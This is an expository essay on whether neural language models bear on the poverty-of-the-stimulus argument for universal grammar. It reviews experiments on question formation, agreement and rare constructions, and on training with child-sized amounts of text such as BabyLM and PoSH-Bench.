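To see what it measures, imagine two languages whose strings record two coin tosses, with each result written twice. In one, the copies are adjacent, as in HHTT. In the other, they alternate, as in HTHT. Each language has four equally likely strings, so the total uncertainty is the same, 2 bits. But suppose a reader can see only one letter back, which means that m is 2. With adjacent copies, the next letter matches the last one 5/6 of the time on average, and with alternating copies it matches only half the time. Leaving aside the end of the string, the 2-local entropies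 are:

- Adjacent copies: −(5/6 × log₂ 5/6 + 1/6 × log₂ 1/6) ≈ 0.65 bits
- Alternating copies: −(1/2 × log₂ 1/2 + 1/2 × log₂ 1/2) = 1 bit

Someya and colleagues rearranged English sentences by reversible rules, which changed the local entropy but not the total uncertainty. They trained transformers on the rearranged sentences, along with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Both kinds of network did worse as local entropy rose. Both also did worse with higher local entropy when trained on strings from randomly generated automata, simple machines that emit a symbol each time they move from one state to another. These strings had no words, meanings or phrases.

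This preference concerns only distance and predictability, not linguistic categories, and the results with automata show that it also operates outside language. It suits language, but it would also suit photographs, in which neighboring points usually have similar colors.

Universal grammar is supposed to do more than suit language. Futrell and Mahowald describe it as applying to no other part of cognition. If suiting language were enough, a limited memory could count as universal grammar, and the two sides would have little left to disagree about.

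### The argument that engineers selected for language

Chemla and Nefdt argue that two processes have optimized today's models, so it is no accident that transformers suit language. First, training adjusts the weights of a single network. Second, engineers and researchers compare networks on standard tests, called benchmarks, and develop the best ones further. Chemla and Nefdt estimate that companies and universities have tried millions of models over the past few decades, with changes ranging from adding a few layers to replacing LSTMs with transformers.

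Benchmarks influence this selection even if nobody trains a model on them. Linguists once thought the limits on moving question words would be hard for neural networks to learn. When models began to pass tests of these limits, researchers took the results as a sign that the technology was working and kept developing it. They then targeted related constructions that models still failed.

Chemla and Nefdt conclude that a model's success with grammar cannot count against nativism, because engineers designed and selected the model to succeed. A fair test would randomly sample learners with no bias specific to language and check whether they learn as people do from the same input. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

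Their argument works against anyone who thinks that almost any learner could acquire a language, but Piantadosi's argument requires a much weaker claim. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument rules out every learner that lacks a bias specific to language, so a single one that learned language from what children hear would refute it, even if engineers had tried a million others first. Selection by engineers therefore matters only if it gave transformers something that operates only on language.

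The history of the field suggests that the selection of architectures mostly worked against built-in biases toward language. Some early successful networks for language had tree-shaped sentence structure built into their computations, but machine learning has since moved toward architectures with less built-in knowledge of their subject. According to Futrell and Mahowald, building in structure does lead networks to the generalizations people find natural, and the networks then need somewhat less text, but they still learn far less efficiently than children. The computations that transformers can perform also don't match the classes of grammar, such as regular and context-free, that linguists use to describe languages.

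Engineers have also trained transformers to classify images and to predict the shapes of proteins. A bias that operated only on language could not explain the architecture's success with proteins. One of Chemla and Nefdt's two answers to such arguments is that engineers still choose an architecture according to the task, and that convolutional networks, once used mainly for vision, have made a comeback in work on language. So an architecture can be usable for many tasks and still be unusually good at one.

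Their other answer is that a large network might have separate parts for language and images, with a mechanism that sends each input to the right part, so its success at both tasks would not show that it performs them in the same way. That is true of a trained network, but the premise is about the network before training. If engineers train one copy of an architecture on text and another on proteins, any part that deals only with text must have developed during training.

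The best candidate for a built-in component that serves only language is the tokenizer. Designers usually derive it from a large body of text before training starts, and many of its units are whole words, prefixes or suffixes, so the model does not have to learn all of these divisions. But byte-pair encoding, a common way of deriving a tokenizer, joins symbols that often occur next to each other, and this would work on any sequence.

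Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the models need so much more text than children because they lack the biases that allow children to learn quickly. If so, the premise that the models start without biases toward language may well be true, and the argument from their success fails because of how much text they need. It would be hard to defend universal grammar with both this objection and the argument from selection, since the first is that the models have too little bias toward language and the second is that they have too much.

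### Training as evolution

Chemla and Nefdt compare the choice between models to natural selection and treat training as the counterpart of a child's learning. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, apply the comparison to training itself. They distinguish three processes that they think the debate has confused:

- Maturation, in which an innate faculty unfolds when a child hears language, much as a body grows when it gets food.
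- Learning, in which an individual gradually builds up knowledge that depends entirely on experience.
- Evolution, in which blind variation and selection change a population over generations.

In their view, training a language model is a kind of evolution. The random starting weights supply variation, each weight adjustment is like a small mutation, and the pressure to predict the next token determines what survives. The amount of text is also closer in scale to evolution than to a childhood. They cite an estimate from ChatGPT that a person would have to read continuously for about 2,855 years to finish the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

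If this is right, a trained model corresponds to a newborn, not an adult speaker. The model may have evolved something like universal grammar during training, so its success would not show that children can learn language without it. To test this, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro suggest checking whether a trained model can learn a human language that was missing from its training data from relatively little text, but struggles with an invented language that violates universal grammar.

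But training does not fit their own definition of evolution very well. It usually involves one network rather than a population, and unlike mutations, the changes to the network's weights are not blind, because the training program calculates which direction will reduce the error.

The comparison is also much weaker for models trained on about as many words as a child hears. At 150 words a minute, a person could read 10 million words aloud in about 46 days without a break, and 100 million in about 15 months. If a model learns a rule from that little text, thousands of years of simulated evolution cannot explain it.

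Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro have a second argument, which does not depend on treating training as evolution. They call the architecture a "digital genome" because attention favors certain kinds of relationship, the layers restrict what the network can represent, the tokenizer fixes the size of the units, and next-token prediction determines which aspects of language the model has to capture. They call this implicit nativism. It is a fair objection to anyone who describes a transformer as a blank slate. But universal grammar is a claim about biases that serve language alone, and most of the features they list would also affect how a transformer learned from music or computer code.

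### Soft preferences instead of hard limits

Futrell and Mahowald agree that language models do not refute innate biases. They think the models cast doubt on the narrower idea that the biases needed to learn a language must be hard limits and specific to language. The biases could instead be soft preferences, and many could also help with other kinds of learning. They add that some soft biases in humans may well be innate and specific to language.

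Their case begins with a discovery about neural networks in general. Researchers used to think that a model could generalize well only if the range of patterns it could represent was limited. Otherwise, it would memorize its training data, like someone who draws a wild curve through every point on a graph when a straight line would do. Experiments seemed to confirm this, because as a model became more flexible, its errors on new data first fell and then rose.

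In the late 2010s, researchers found that if they kept making a network more flexible, past the point where it could memorize all its training data, its errors on new data often fell again, an effect called double descent. The large network can still fit the data with a wild curve, but training tends to produce a simpler one.

Generative linguists reasoned much as the older theory of learning did. They thought that learners need restrictions, and that these restrictions might explain the patterns human languages share. Futrell and Mahowald still consider this hypothesis viable, but no longer logically necessary. Double descent does not show that children lack hard limits, because it is a finding about artificial networks, and the large networks that handle language best have been trained on far more text than a child encounters.

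Information locality is one of their two main examples of a soft preference. They trace it in models to the task of predicting the next token. In people, researchers usually attribute it to limited memory, which makes it hard to connect words that are far apart. A transformer does not have that difficulty, because attention gives it direct access to every earlier token in its input. Two learners can therefore share a preference for different reasons. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, want to use the biases of models to form hypotheses about human ones, and they acknowledge that this requires assuming something about how the two kinds of memory are related.

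Their other example is low sensitivity. A rule is sensitive if small changes to the input often change the answer. For example, there are 16 strings of four digits where each digit is 0 or 1, and four ways to change one digit in each string, which makes 64 possible changes. Only 8 of these change the answer if the rule is "the string contains at least one 1", but all 64 do if the rule is "the string contains an odd number of 1s".

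Human languages seem to avoid rules of the second kind. Futrell and Mahowald know of no language in which a word is well formed only if it contains an odd number of some sound, although such a rule would be very easy to write down. People find this kind of calculation hard when language does call for it. For example, a listener has to count the "nots" to work out whether someone who is "not not not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one.

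Transformers can represent the odd-number rule. But Futrell and Mahowald cite Hahn and Rofin (2024), who show that a slight change to the weights that produce such a rule gives a different, less sensitive rule. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to arrive at the exact weights such a rule needs. Like the preference for nearby words, this bias toward less sensitive rules suits language but does not depend on linguistic categories, and it applies equally to strings of digits.

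Soft biases can lead to reliable results in animals. In a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport give the example of how ducklings become attached to their mother. Once it can walk, a duckling will follow almost any moving object, but it becomes more attached to a real duck or a sphere than to other shapes, and more attached if it has to climb over hurdles to keep up. Later it begins to fear new objects, which ends the process. In nature, these biases nearly always lead a duckling to follow a duck.

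The example supports the idea that innate biases can be soft, but not that soft biases must be domain-general, since a preference for following duck-like objects serves attachment and little else. A child could similarly have soft preferences that apply only to language.

### Whether "domain-general" means anything

In another commentary on the article, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski object to the distinction between soft and hard biases. They argue that the supposedly soft biases rest on unstated hard ones, including a fixed set of hypotheses the learner can represent and assumptions about how the data are sampled. They also argue that information locality and low sensitivity depend on the model and the task, and that biases called domain-general are domain-specific biases of another kind. They add, citing Wolpert's later work on the no-free-lunch theorems, that a bias helps only to the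 extent that it matches the tasks a learner faces. Anyone who recommends a bias for language should therefore state precisely how it matches language.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that this makes the terms trivial. Every learner has some hard limits, since none can consider a hypothesis that no computer could represent. Researchers were surprised that those limits explain so little about how large networks generalize, compared with the networks' soft preferences. If "domain-specific" means only that a bias depends on the learner's architecture, every learner is domain-specific. Futrell and Mahowald use what they regard as the standard meaning in cognitive science, by which language models are domain-general because their biases do not limit them to learning language.

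They are right that the distinction is worth keeping, and the preference for nearby symbols shows that researchers can test it. The demand for precision is also reasonable, and local entropy partly meets it for one bias. But the definition in their reply is too weak for the argument about innateness. Children also learn to recognize faces and ride bicycles, so they are not limited to learning language either. Generative linguists claim that part of a child's mind, not all of it, operates only on language.

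Each part of a transformer has to meet the same standard. Attention, the layers and next-token prediction all work on any sequence of symbols, and the tokenizer is at most a partial exception, so the premise is plausible for the architecture. It is not yet established, because the biases that matter also come from how training unfolds, which researchers understand less well. Futrell and Mahowald themselves write that some sources of bias in large networks are specific to language, though they do not identify them.

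## What networks infer when the deciding sentences are missing

To test whether a network is biased toward phrase structure, researchers can train it on sentences that fit two rules equally well and then see how it handles sentences where the rules disagree. Most have used two possible rules for forming English questions, "front the first auxiliary" and "front the main clause's auxiliary". If nothing in the training data favors either rule, the network's choice must come from its own bias. It is hard to ensure that the data are neutral, because sentences that are not questions can also carry evidence about the rule.

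### Training on sentences that fit both rules

Later studies have mostly followed the design of *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). Its sentences come from a small artificial version of English with a 75-word vocabulary, in which every verb has an auxiliary ("do", "does", "don't" or "doesn't"). In each of the 100,000 training examples, the network reads a statement followed by a marker indicating whether to copy the statement exactly or turn it into the matching question.

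| Statement | Training includes a copy? | Training includes the question? |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak by the zebra. | Yes | Yes |
| The newts do see my yak who does fly. | Yes | Yes |
| The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | Yes | No |

In the first two statements, the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules give the same question. The test uses statements of the third kind. A network that fronts the main clause's auxiliary begins its question with "Do", and one that fronts the first auxiliary begins with "Don't", so the first word shows which rule it used. An accuracy of 100% means that the network follows the phrase-based rule, while 0% means that it has learned the word-order rule and follows it consistently.

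McCoy and colleagues added a second test to check whether a preference for one rule was specific to questions. The network has to put "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The phrase-based rule gives "swims", which agrees with the subject "zebra", and the word-order rule gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun. In each training sentence, the nouns are either all singular or all plural, so both rules give the correct verb.

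### Recurrent networks and networks built around trees

McCoy and colleagues tested three kinds of recurrent network, the older family that includes LSTMs. They trained each version, with and without attention, 100 times. Median accuracy on questions ranged from 1% to 78%, depending on the kind of network and the kind of attention, and the LSTMs never had a median above 5%. Copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples scored from 17% to 90%. On the tense test, every network that read words in sequence had a median of 5% or less, so even the networks that did well on questions had no general preference for rules based on phrases.

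They also built networks that combined words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, following a tree supplied with each sentence. When the trees showed the correct phrase structure, these networks scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. With trees of the wrong shape, they scored 5% and 7%. A sequential network scored only 35% and 0%, even though brackets in its input marked the correct phrases.

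McCoy and colleagues concluded that networks may need syntactic structure built into their architecture to generalize as people do, which would support a language-specific bias. But the bias of their tree networks was soft, and these networks learned the word-order rule perfectly when the training questions clearly followed it.

### Longer training and a different objective

In early experiments, transformers also learned the word-order rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that those experiments had ended training too soon. Researchers often stop when accuracy on familiar sentence types stops improving. Murty and colleagues continued to 300,000 steps on the same 100,000 examples, with ten sets of starting weights. At the usual stopping point, average accuracy on the deciding sentences was below 40% for questions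 and below 50% for tense. By the end it had reached about 80%, and several networks were nearly perfect. Networks of medium depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely learned the phrase-based rule.

The earlier experiments also differed in what they trained the networks to do. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five training objectives on five tasks, including questions in English and German. The two most important objectives differ in which words count toward the network's error. Take "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question. Counting punctuation and the marker between the two sentences, the sequence has 21 tokens, of which the last ten are the question:

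- Next-word prediction: the error is −Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens), summed over i = 1 to 21.
- Mapping statements to questions: the sum covers only i = 12 to 21.

A network trained to map statements to questions gains nothing from predicting the statement itself. Ahuja and colleagues found that next-word prediction was the only training objective that led to high accuracy on all five tasks. On English questions, five networks trained this way averaged 76%, and some reached 100%. They suggest that phrase structure is the simplest way to predict whole sentences, even if moving the first auxiliary to the front is a simpler way to form a question.

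The training objective also mattered for a recurrent network, which learned the phrase-based rule for questions when it predicted every word but not when it mapped statements to questions. A network can therefore learn that rule without an architecture built around trees. Results from one variant make the contrast between objectives less sharp. In this variant, a transformer read the statement and the question as a single sequence, as in next-word prediction, but was trained only to predict the question. With 12 layers, it averaged 60% on English questions, and on some other tasks it did as well as a transformer trained to predict every word.

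High scores on the tense test are also weaker evidence than high scores on questions. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the subject is always the first noun in those sentences, so "agree with the first noun" gives the right answer without grouping words into phrases. Transformers trained to map past-tense sentences to the present did well on the test, but their internal computations showed little sign of tree structure.

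A transformer can contain both rules at once. Early in training, when a network was getting 30% of the deciding questions right, Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention components without changing any weights. Depending on which components they switched off, the smaller network that remained scored either 100%, following the phrase-based rule, or 0%, following the word-order rule. They could still find both smaller networks late in training. But when they added 10,000 examples that only the phrase-based rule could explain, they could no longer find one that followed the word-order rule.

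### The role of complex statements

The statements that the network copies include the kind that appears in the test, such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". Ahuja and colleagues found that accuracy on questions fell sharply when they removed the copying task. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) worked out which copied statements matter. They kept all the training questions, varied the statements, and trained 50 transformers on each mixture to predict the next word.

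None of the 50 networks learned the phrase-based rule without statements that have a clause inside the subject. This held whether the training set had no copied statements or only ones like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where the extra clause comes at the end. When all the copied statements had a clause inside the subject, most networks strongly favored the phrase-based rule.

Qin and colleagues explain the difference by what it takes to predict a verb. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", "does" comes right after its subject, so neighboring words are enough. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause separates "does" from "unicorn". Because such clauses vary in length, tracking phrases becomes the more efficient method. These statements are indirect evidence because they show that the language has phrases without showing how it forms questions.

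When 10% of the statements had their extra clause at the end, some networks learned the phrase-based rule, some learned the word-order rule, and others alternated between the two throughout training. When 99% did, the networks reliably learned the word-order rule, even though the remaining 1% contained evidence for the phrase-based rule. Networks memorized the structures of the complex statements when there were fewer than five distinct ones, and reliably learned the phrase-based rule only when there were 50 or more.

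Qin and colleagues find some support for each side of the debate in these results. Simple sentences alone did not lead a transformer to the phrase-based rule, so a learner that heard only those would need a stronger bias. But a learner can acquire the rule for questions without hearing the deciding questions if other sentences are rich enough. The argument about children then depends on how often and in how many forms they hear clauses inside subjects. Identical networks trained on the same data also ended up with different rules, while children learning English end up with the same one, which is a problem for using these networks as models of children.

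### Indirect evidence or a bias already present

Ahuja and colleagues tried to explain the transformers' choice by scoring grammars on their simplicity and their fit to the data, as Perfors and colleagues had done with the speech of Adam's parents. They used a simpler task, predicting whether a verb is singular or plural. They wrote a context-free grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects and a regular grammar in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. For comparison, they added a plain list of sentence types and a grammar that lets any category follow any other.

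They scored the grammars on two sets of sentence types, one with 120 types and one with 12. Every type fitted both agreement rules. The scores are natural logarithms, so higher (less negative) is better, and the total is the sum of simplicity and fit:

| Grammar | Simplicity (120 types) | Fit (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the subject | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −203 |
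| Agreement with the nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of all types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any category after any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | **−172** |

The list fits best because it gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, and 120 × ln(1/120) is about −574. But it needs so many rules that its simplicity score is very poor. With 120 types, agreement with the subject scores 229 higher than agreement with the nearest noun, a factor of e²²⁹, or about 10⁹⁹. With 12 types, the grammar with almost no structure scores highest.

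Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of each kind behaved accordingly. Those trained on 120 types made the verb agree with the subject nearly 100% of the time. Those trained on 12 types did so about half the time, showing no preference for either rule. Always agreeing with the first noun would get every verb in a sentence right only 33% of the time. The networks trained on 120 types did much better, so they were not just using that shortcut.

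Futrell and Mahowald read this work as a case of Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. The comparison gives them some support, because only the variety of the sentences changed, while the network and the number of sentences stayed the same. But every training sentence fitted both rules, so the learner needed some bias to settle on one. In the Bayesian calculation, that bias is a preference for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. It does not favor phrases as such, and with 12 sentence types it favors a grammar without them. Qin and colleagues' results also count against a strong built-in preference for phrases, because their transformers followed the word-order rule whenever the complex statements were missing.

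The most plausible reading is that a general bias toward simplicity leads networks to use phrases when the data are rich enough to make phrases the simpler description. The evidence is still thin, consisting of one task and two sets of sentences. The larger set has both relative clauses and more variety, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation between the best-scoring grammar and the transformers' behavior, and they leave open whether the networks contain anything like these grammars.

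### Removing a construction from ordinary text

Yang and colleagues caution that most positive results on question formation rely on synthetic data. Another kind of experiment starts with ordinary text, removes every example of a construction, and tests whether a model learns it anyway. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained transformers on 100 million words of text. They detected 2,448 examples of the construction in that text, about 0.02% of all utterances.

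The test used 2,027 new examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model passed an example if it preferred the original to all four altered versions. For "a beautiful five days", these were "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The scoring corrected for how common the individual words are. A model that guessed would pass (1/2)⁴ of the examples, or 6.25%. Models trained on the full text passed about 70%, and those trained without the 2,448 examples passed 47%. Models that only counted sequences of two or four words passed 0%.

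The filter may have missed some examples. To test whether this mattered, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the examples they had found with a scrambled version such as "a five beautiful days", as if the filter had missed 300 cases of a different construction. The results hardly changed, so a few missed examples probably do not explain the 47%. Other models saw the order "five beautiful a days" in place of every real example. They learned that order less well (37%) than models that never saw the real construction learned the real one.

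The researchers also removed related constructions from the training text to find the source of this knowledge. The models gave "a beautiful five days" a lower score if they had never seen phrases like "a few days" or sentences like "Six months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Removing the same amount of text at random had a smaller effect. But part of the knowledge was more superficial. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and the score also fell when the researchers evened out those frequencies.

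Patil and colleagues (2024) used the same method on constructions from standard grammar tests and, according to Misra and Mahowald, also found evidence of generalization. Yang and colleagues object that this work used text written for adults. Misra and Mahowald's experiment also used 100 million words, at least twice what a child hears by age five, and nobody has proposed that the construction in "a beautiful five days" is innate. These experiments undermine the step from "learners never hear this construction" to "learners could not have worked it out". How far that applies to the constructions in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on whether children hear related constructions that are equally helpful.

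### Evidence in one language, a test in another

If a network learned from its training data that languages have phrases, that knowledge should help it with a new language. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* by training small transformers on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text in one language and then on 50 million tokens of English. They removed English sentences in which a noun comes between a subject and its verb, and sentences with embedded clauses, so the remaining text fitted both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun". They also varied whether half of the first-language text contained sentences that decide between these rules. The difference in later accuracy on English agreement measures what the network carried over.

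| First language | Accuracy without deciding evidence (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Gain (points) | Gain with no shared vocabulary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04 | 61.49 | 5.45 | 0.79 |
| German | 52.83 | 54.52 | 1.68 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 51.07 | 52.11 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.24 | 51.77 | 0.53 | −0.26 |

Chance is 50%, so even the best result is modest. The gains for Russian and Japanese were too small to distinguish from zero. On a second test with only 130 sentence pairs, English produced a larger gain of 8.53 points, but German produced a loss of 2.54 points.

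For the last column, the researchers gave every word a new code in the second stage of training, even when both stages were in English. In that case the second language had exactly the same grammar but an unfamiliar vocabulary, and the gain almost disappeared. With 1,000 shared tokens, the gain from English to English came back in full. The network's knowledge of agreement was evidently tied to particular words and did not work as a general expectation about languages.

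McCoy and colleagues had seen something similar in recurrent networks. They trained one network on questions and tense together, with clear evidence for a rule based on phrases in only one task. This evidence barely affected the other task, except that accuracy on tense rose from 4% to 99% when the sentences in both tasks had auxiliaries. McCoy and colleagues think even this was not transfer between rules, because the question data happened to include examples of the agreement that the tense test required.

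Yamaguchi and colleagues borrow the design of poverty-of-the-stimulus experiments but do not claim that their results bear on the original debate about children. They also froze most of the network during the second stage, so it could adjust little more than its representations of words. If the whole network had been free to change, it might have reused more of what it had learned.

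## Models trained on as much language as a child hears

Piantadosi's second premise is that a language model's input is no richer than a child's. Most of the experiments on missing evidence used artificial sentences or text written for adults, so they do not test this premise. Testing it properly requires estimating how much language children hear and training models on about that much.

### The size of the gap

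Yang and colleagues collected three estimates of how many words a child hears by age five:

- Hart and Risley (1992): 15 to 55 million
- Gilkerson and colleagues (2017): 10 to 35 million
- Frank (2023): 6 to 60 million

They settled on a range of 10 to 50 million.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reports training its V4 models, released in April 2026, on more than 32 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one. In Yang and colleagues' collection of simple English, 10 million words came to about 15 million tokens. At 1.5 tokens per word, 33 trillion tokens are 22 trillion words, and the ratios are:

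- 22 trillion ÷ 50 million = 440,000
- 22 trillion ÷ 10 million = 2.2 million

The conversion is rough, because DeepSeek's training text covers many languages and includes technical papers, but a different rate would not change the comparison much. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 3 million years to hear 22 trillion words. The gap has also grown. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a 2023 competition, estimated that models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children, who learn from fewer than 100 million. DeepSeek's training text is 220,000 times as large as 100 million words.

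### What a word count leaves out

Children get information that text does not contain. They can see what people are talking about, follow their gestures and gaze, and get a response when they say something. Speech also has rhythm and intonation, which often mark where a phrase begins or ends. But children can learn language without some of this information. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites a study of Tsimane children, who live in a society of foragers and farmers and hear very little speech addressed to them.

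Text has advantages of its own. It comes divided into words, with consistent spelling and punctuation at the ends of sentences. A child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, spoken by people with different voices. Written sentences are also longer, averaging 23 words in Yang and colleagues' Wikipedia text compared with 7 in their child-like text. Longer sentences may help a network, since Qin and colleagues found that transformers needed varied, complex sentences to learn a phrase-based rule.

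Training can also repeat the same text many times. Bazin and colleagues report that most of the models they reviewed made 3 to 10 passes over their training text. After ten passes over 10 million words, a model has processed 100 million. The organizers of one competition defended repeated passes by arguing that people can return to their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a substantial assumption about how children learn, and that the organizers did not justify it.

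A child and a model can receive the same number of words but quite different evidence. The model might fail because text lacks something the child has, or succeed because of spaces, punctuation or repetition.

### The BabyLM challenges

Since 2023, researchers have competed each year in the BabyLM Challenge to build the best language model from a limited amount of text. The two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. The larger amount is well above what a child hears by age five. A child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year would need 14 to 50 years to hear that much.

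Only part of the official 100-million-word collection resembles what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 28% of the collection comes from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. The rest is mostly children's books, film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and adult conversation. Competitors may substitute their own text.

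The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Individual people choose the grammatical sentence nearly 90% of the time, and the combined judgment of several people is right 96% of the time.

| Model | Round | Training words | BLiMP score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 2024 | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT | 2024 | 100 million | 86 |
| GPT-2, for comparison | 2025 | 100 million | 75 |
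| Ten leading entries | 2026 (September) | 10 million | 67–73 |
| Best entry so far | 2026 (May) | 100 million | 81 |

The figures for the first two rounds come from Bazin and colleagues. The September scores come from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), and the May score comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides.

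The 2026 models did worse on grammar than GPT-BERT did two years earlier with the same number of words. One likely reason is that competitors could make as many passes over the text as they liked before 2025, whereas the organizers now allow about ten. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that models trained with more computing power did better. The comparison is inexact because the September entries were the leaders on an average of nine measures, only one of which was BLiMP. But *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) reports similar scores, between 68% and 72%, for six models trained on 10 million words of the 2026 collection. Some of GPT-BERT's success may therefore have come from a kind of repetition that children do not get.

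In 2025, 15 teams submitted 32 models to the BabyLM Challenge. Many teams presented the training text in order of difficulty, as parents are sometimes thought to do, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best results came from changes to the architecture or the training objective. Some models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. This shows that a network can learn much of ordinary English grammar from 100 million words, without needing trillions.

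The organizers also tried to supply some of what text lacks. In one track, competitors could train on images with captions, and in another, a larger model could give feedback on what the smaller one wrote. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry with images beat the organizers' own models, and no entry with feedback beat the best text-only ones. Both tracks attracted few entries, and the organizers discontinued them as separate competitions in 2026. These results are weak evidence about children, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for a parent talking about a toy the child is holding. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the image data they provided may have held the models back.

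It is also unclear whether training on child-directed speech helps models learn syntax. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared it with training on Wikipedia in English, French and German and got inconsistent results. In English, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either kind had the same BLiMP score. Bazin and colleagues argue that models must learn differently from children, because otherwise more child-like input should make a difference. That conclusion is plausible but does not follow from these scores alone, since researchers still dispute how much child-directed speech helps children.

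BLiMP mostly tests constructions that occur in any large collection of text, while the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns rare ones. The first challenge also included a test closer to that argument, which measured whether models favor grammatical rules over superficial ones. Models learned from examples that fitted both a superficial rule, such as "does 'the' come before 'a'?", and a grammatical one, such as "does the main verb end in '-ing'?" Bazin and colleagues report that the winning model trained on 100 million words weakly favored the grammatical rule. Most of the other models, including the winner trained on 10 million words, favored the superficial one.

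### Testing the rare constructions

In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), an early test of question formation on child-like input, Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on about 10 million words from CHILDES. They then checked whether the networks turned statements into questions by the phrase-based rule or the word-order rule. Bazin and colleagues report that neither kind of network followed the phrase-based rule.

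Yang and colleagues built a broader test, PoSH-Bench, around four constructions that linguists often cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments.

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | *Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | *Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | *The boy said the girl likes himself. |
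| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | *Who do you wanna laugh? |

An island is a phrase that a question word cannot move out of. "After seeing Jack" is one, so "who" cannot move out of it to ask about the person seen. Binding links a word like "herself" to the person it refers to, who in these sentences must be the subject of the same clause. The "wanna" rule limits when English speakers contract "want to". "Who do you want to laugh?" asks which person should laugh, so "who" is the understood subject of "laugh" and belongs between "want" and "to", which prevents the contraction. Nothing belongs between them in "When do you wanna laugh?", so the contraction is allowed.

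The test has nine subcategories of 500 minimal pairs each. Three cover questions and differ in the kind of clause inside the subject. Three cover islands, two cover binding and one covers "wanna".

Yang and colleagues assembled training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, meant to resemble the language a child hears. Three quarters of the smallest set is transcribed speech, including 4 million words from CHILDES, and the rest is simple written English. One million words come from TinyStories, children's stories written by AI. The models that wrote them had learned from far more text, so the stories are not entirely independent of adult-scale data.

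Yang and colleagues then removed the direct evidence from the three smaller collections. For questions, they took out every question whose subject contains a relative clause, about 0.22% of all sentences. They checked 1,000 remaining questions with two or more auxiliaries and found none that would decide between the rules. They kept statements with a clause inside the subject, so the models still had the kind of indirect evidence that Qin and colleagues had found important. For binding, Yang and colleagues removed sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before a word like "herself", another 0.067%. For islands and "wanna", there was no direct evidence to remove. In a second version, they put the direct evidence back at its natural rate.

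They trained GPT-2-style transformers with about 30 million weights for the smallest collection and 110 million for the others. They trained three copies for each condition and averaged the scores, with 50% expected from guessing. They also trained a 5-gram model, which uses counts of word sequences to predict each word from the four before it.

| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words (%) | 30 million (%) | 50 million (%) | 100 million, nothing removed (%) | 5-gram model, 10 million (%) |
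|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 45.3 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 77.4 |

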